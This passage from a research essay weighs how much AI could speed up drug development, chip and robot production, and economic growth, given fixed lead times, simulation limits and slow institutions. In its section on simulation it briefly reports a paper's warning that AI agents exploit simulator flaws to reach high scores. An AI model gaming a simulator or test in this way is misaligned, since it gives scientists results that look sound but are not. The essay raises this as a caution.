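| 10 | 10 | 11.7 months | 16.2 months |

If AI speeds up thinking tenfold rather than 100-fold, and laboratory work tenfold rather than 25-fold, the project takes just over five months longer. Doubling the fixed time adds about as much. For very advanced AI, knowing how much of a project's time is fixed is therefore at least as important as knowing the exact speed-up.

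### Can simulation replace the test?

Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models, or even simulations, will predict what happens in people well enough to reduce the number of rounds of clinical trials.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. It argues that when ideas take almost no effort to produce, the backlog moves to laboratory experiments. The paper describes many simulations as crude approximations and warns that AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well only because of a flaw in the simulator. It recommends using simulations to decide which experiments are worth running, but says science can't treat them as equivalent to the experiments themselves.

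The cases mostly support this view. Simulation worked best where engineers understood the physics and could check its predictions against real parts, as with the speed of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and the springback of steel panels.

A simulation that screened out drugs likely to fail could still save years. About 31% of drugs pass Phase 2. If a simulation let through 90% of the drugs that would pass and only 20% of those that would fail, 67% of the drugs entering Phase 2 would pass. A company would then need about four candidates, instead of nine, for each drug it submitted for approval. No simulation seems to be that good yet, since AI-enabled drugs have done no better than others in Phase 2.

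Tomašev and colleagues also point out that trial volunteers are limited. If AI designs a different drug for each small group of patients, each trial has fewer people to recruit from. Larger effects could make up for this, because a trial needs only about a sixth as many deaths to detect a halving of the risk of death as to detect a cut of a quarter. Splitting a disease's patients into six equal groups would therefore leave the wait roughly unchanged if the tailored drugs halved the risk and the general drug cut it by only a quarter.

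### How quickly institutions change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the transformation would take that long even if AI improved arbitrarily fast, because people still have to turn it into products and change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings and jobs around it.

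Safety slows this process further. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road tests only as fast as was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, including drug trials, and don't think society should remove them. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply to Amodei on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also puts more weight than he does on human imperfections and legal constraints.

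Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is about adoption, which begins after the lead time ends and the product is ready. Adoption can also be very fast, as it was for dexamethasone in British hospitals. Slow adoption lengthens a project mainly when the people working on it have to change their methods first. All eight researchers in the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit.

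Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replies in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that slow adoption could delay rapid growth by a few years but not prevent it. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and says that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that comparison because, although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an internet forum, accuses them of picking measures that suit their argument. Their figures are also old, and Binder says that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

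Binder also thinks regulation can't stop the change for long, because a state or country that bans robots would lose the business to one that allows them. China's draft testing rules for cars are a counterexample, because they would slow one of the world's fastest car industries. In the United States, the FDA has sped up some drug reviews. Governments can evidently change their rules within a year or two, in either direction, so an estimate of decades looks too pessimistic for review time, though it is more plausible for tests on people, where the rules protect patients from real risks.

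### Feedback loops with different delays

AI could help build more capacity, which would shorten queues such as the one for gas turbines. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has made some of the boldest estimates of how fast this could happen. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops through which AI could help produce better AI or more of it. They expect growth that depends on hardware to start more gradually than growth through software alone. The chip cases suggest how long each round of hardware growth might take today.

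| Loop | What AI improves | Delay in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs and training methods | Weeks to months to train a large model |
| Chip design | The performance of each chip | About 13 months from tape-out to planned first use for Jalapeño |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Three to five years to build a factory and reach full output, by TSMC's estimate |

At those speeds, the production loop could complete only two or three cycles in a decade, while the software loop could complete dozens. AI could therefore get much better at reasoning before it has many more chips to run on.

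Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* applies the idea to the whole physical economy. In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. In the last stage, tiny machines build things almost atom by atom.

The tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with the factories in the earlier cases. If a chip factory's machines are already busy 95% of the time, better management can raise their use by only about 5%. The rest would have to come from faster processes, fewer defects or new factories. Tenfold growth is a little over three doublings, so reaching it in four years would mean doubling about every 14 months, which is less time than most Western companies need to build a factory.

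### An economy that doubles every year

Binder reaches a similar figure for a fully automated economy using a different method. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used them to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and most of the output went into building more robots, machines and factories. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

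A simple formula shows how lead times affect such growth. Suppose existing factories produce enough each year to build new capacity equal to a share r of their own, and each new factory takes L years to build. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = r × e^(−g × L)

The exponential term is there because companies started today's new factories L years ago, when the economy was smaller. If output doubles in a year without any delay, r is 0.69. The last column of the table shows what would happen if factories were ten times as productive.

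| Time to build a factory | Doubling time, r = 0.69 | Doubling time, r = 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 3.7 months |
| 1 year | 19 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 years | 29 months | 11 months |

Lead times make only a moderate difference to growth at today's productivity, which supports Binder's conclusion. They matter far more if AI makes factories much more productive. With a three-year lead time, a tenfold gain in productivity makes growth only about two and a half times faster.

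In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. If factories took six months to build, each would have to produce more than two billion times its own capacity per year to keep up that pace. Weekly doubling would need production equipment that can be built in days or weeks, much as some microbes can copy themselves in hours.

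### The first few years

Binder's estimate of yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated. Getting there would take longer, because today's factories make few robots and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four.

The current wait for a large transformer is also about four years, and gas turbine makers plan to increase their yearly capacity by only about half by 2030. Solar farms could supply power without turbines, but large ones still need transformers and grid connections. The industry tables are probably too coarse to show such bottlenecks, since they group foundries that cast single-crystal turbine blades with many simpler foundries.

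In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine individual parts and factories. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a Western car factory could take six to ten months.

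The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If all the reducers now produced went into humanoid robots, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need accuracy only to a few thousandths of a millimetre and don't require a cleanroom. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

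Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years, but that figure includes machines of every shape. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Their estimate could therefore be too low if AI is as capable as Binder assumes. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in the Second World War, which suggests that even an urgent build-up takes time.

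The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects very fast industrial growth. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, described one hopeful picture of 2030 in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Most people's lives would be largely the same, while robot factories in nearby special economic zones made everything they needed.

AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to limit robot production severely. World output still grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, doubling every 16 months on average. At today's productivity, the formula allows this only if factories take about six months to build, the shortest time China has achieved for a robot factory. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took 43 months, so the scenario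 requires either much shorter lead times than that or far more productive factories.

The AI Futures Project's regular forecasts, including the *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concern milestones in cognitive work, such as the full automation of coding. If AI reaches those milestones sooner, the industrial build-up can start sooner, but each factory still takes time to build.

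Forecasters also disagree about whether AI can learn skills that nobody has written down. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could run factories, mines and robots without human help. Cotra thinks this could happen soon, while Lee thinks it might never.

Binder argues that a few tasks only humans can do would not hold growth back for long. If one task in 20 still needed people, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This depends on the freed workers learning the remaining task quickly, and TSMC's shortage of equipment installers in Arizona suggests they may not.
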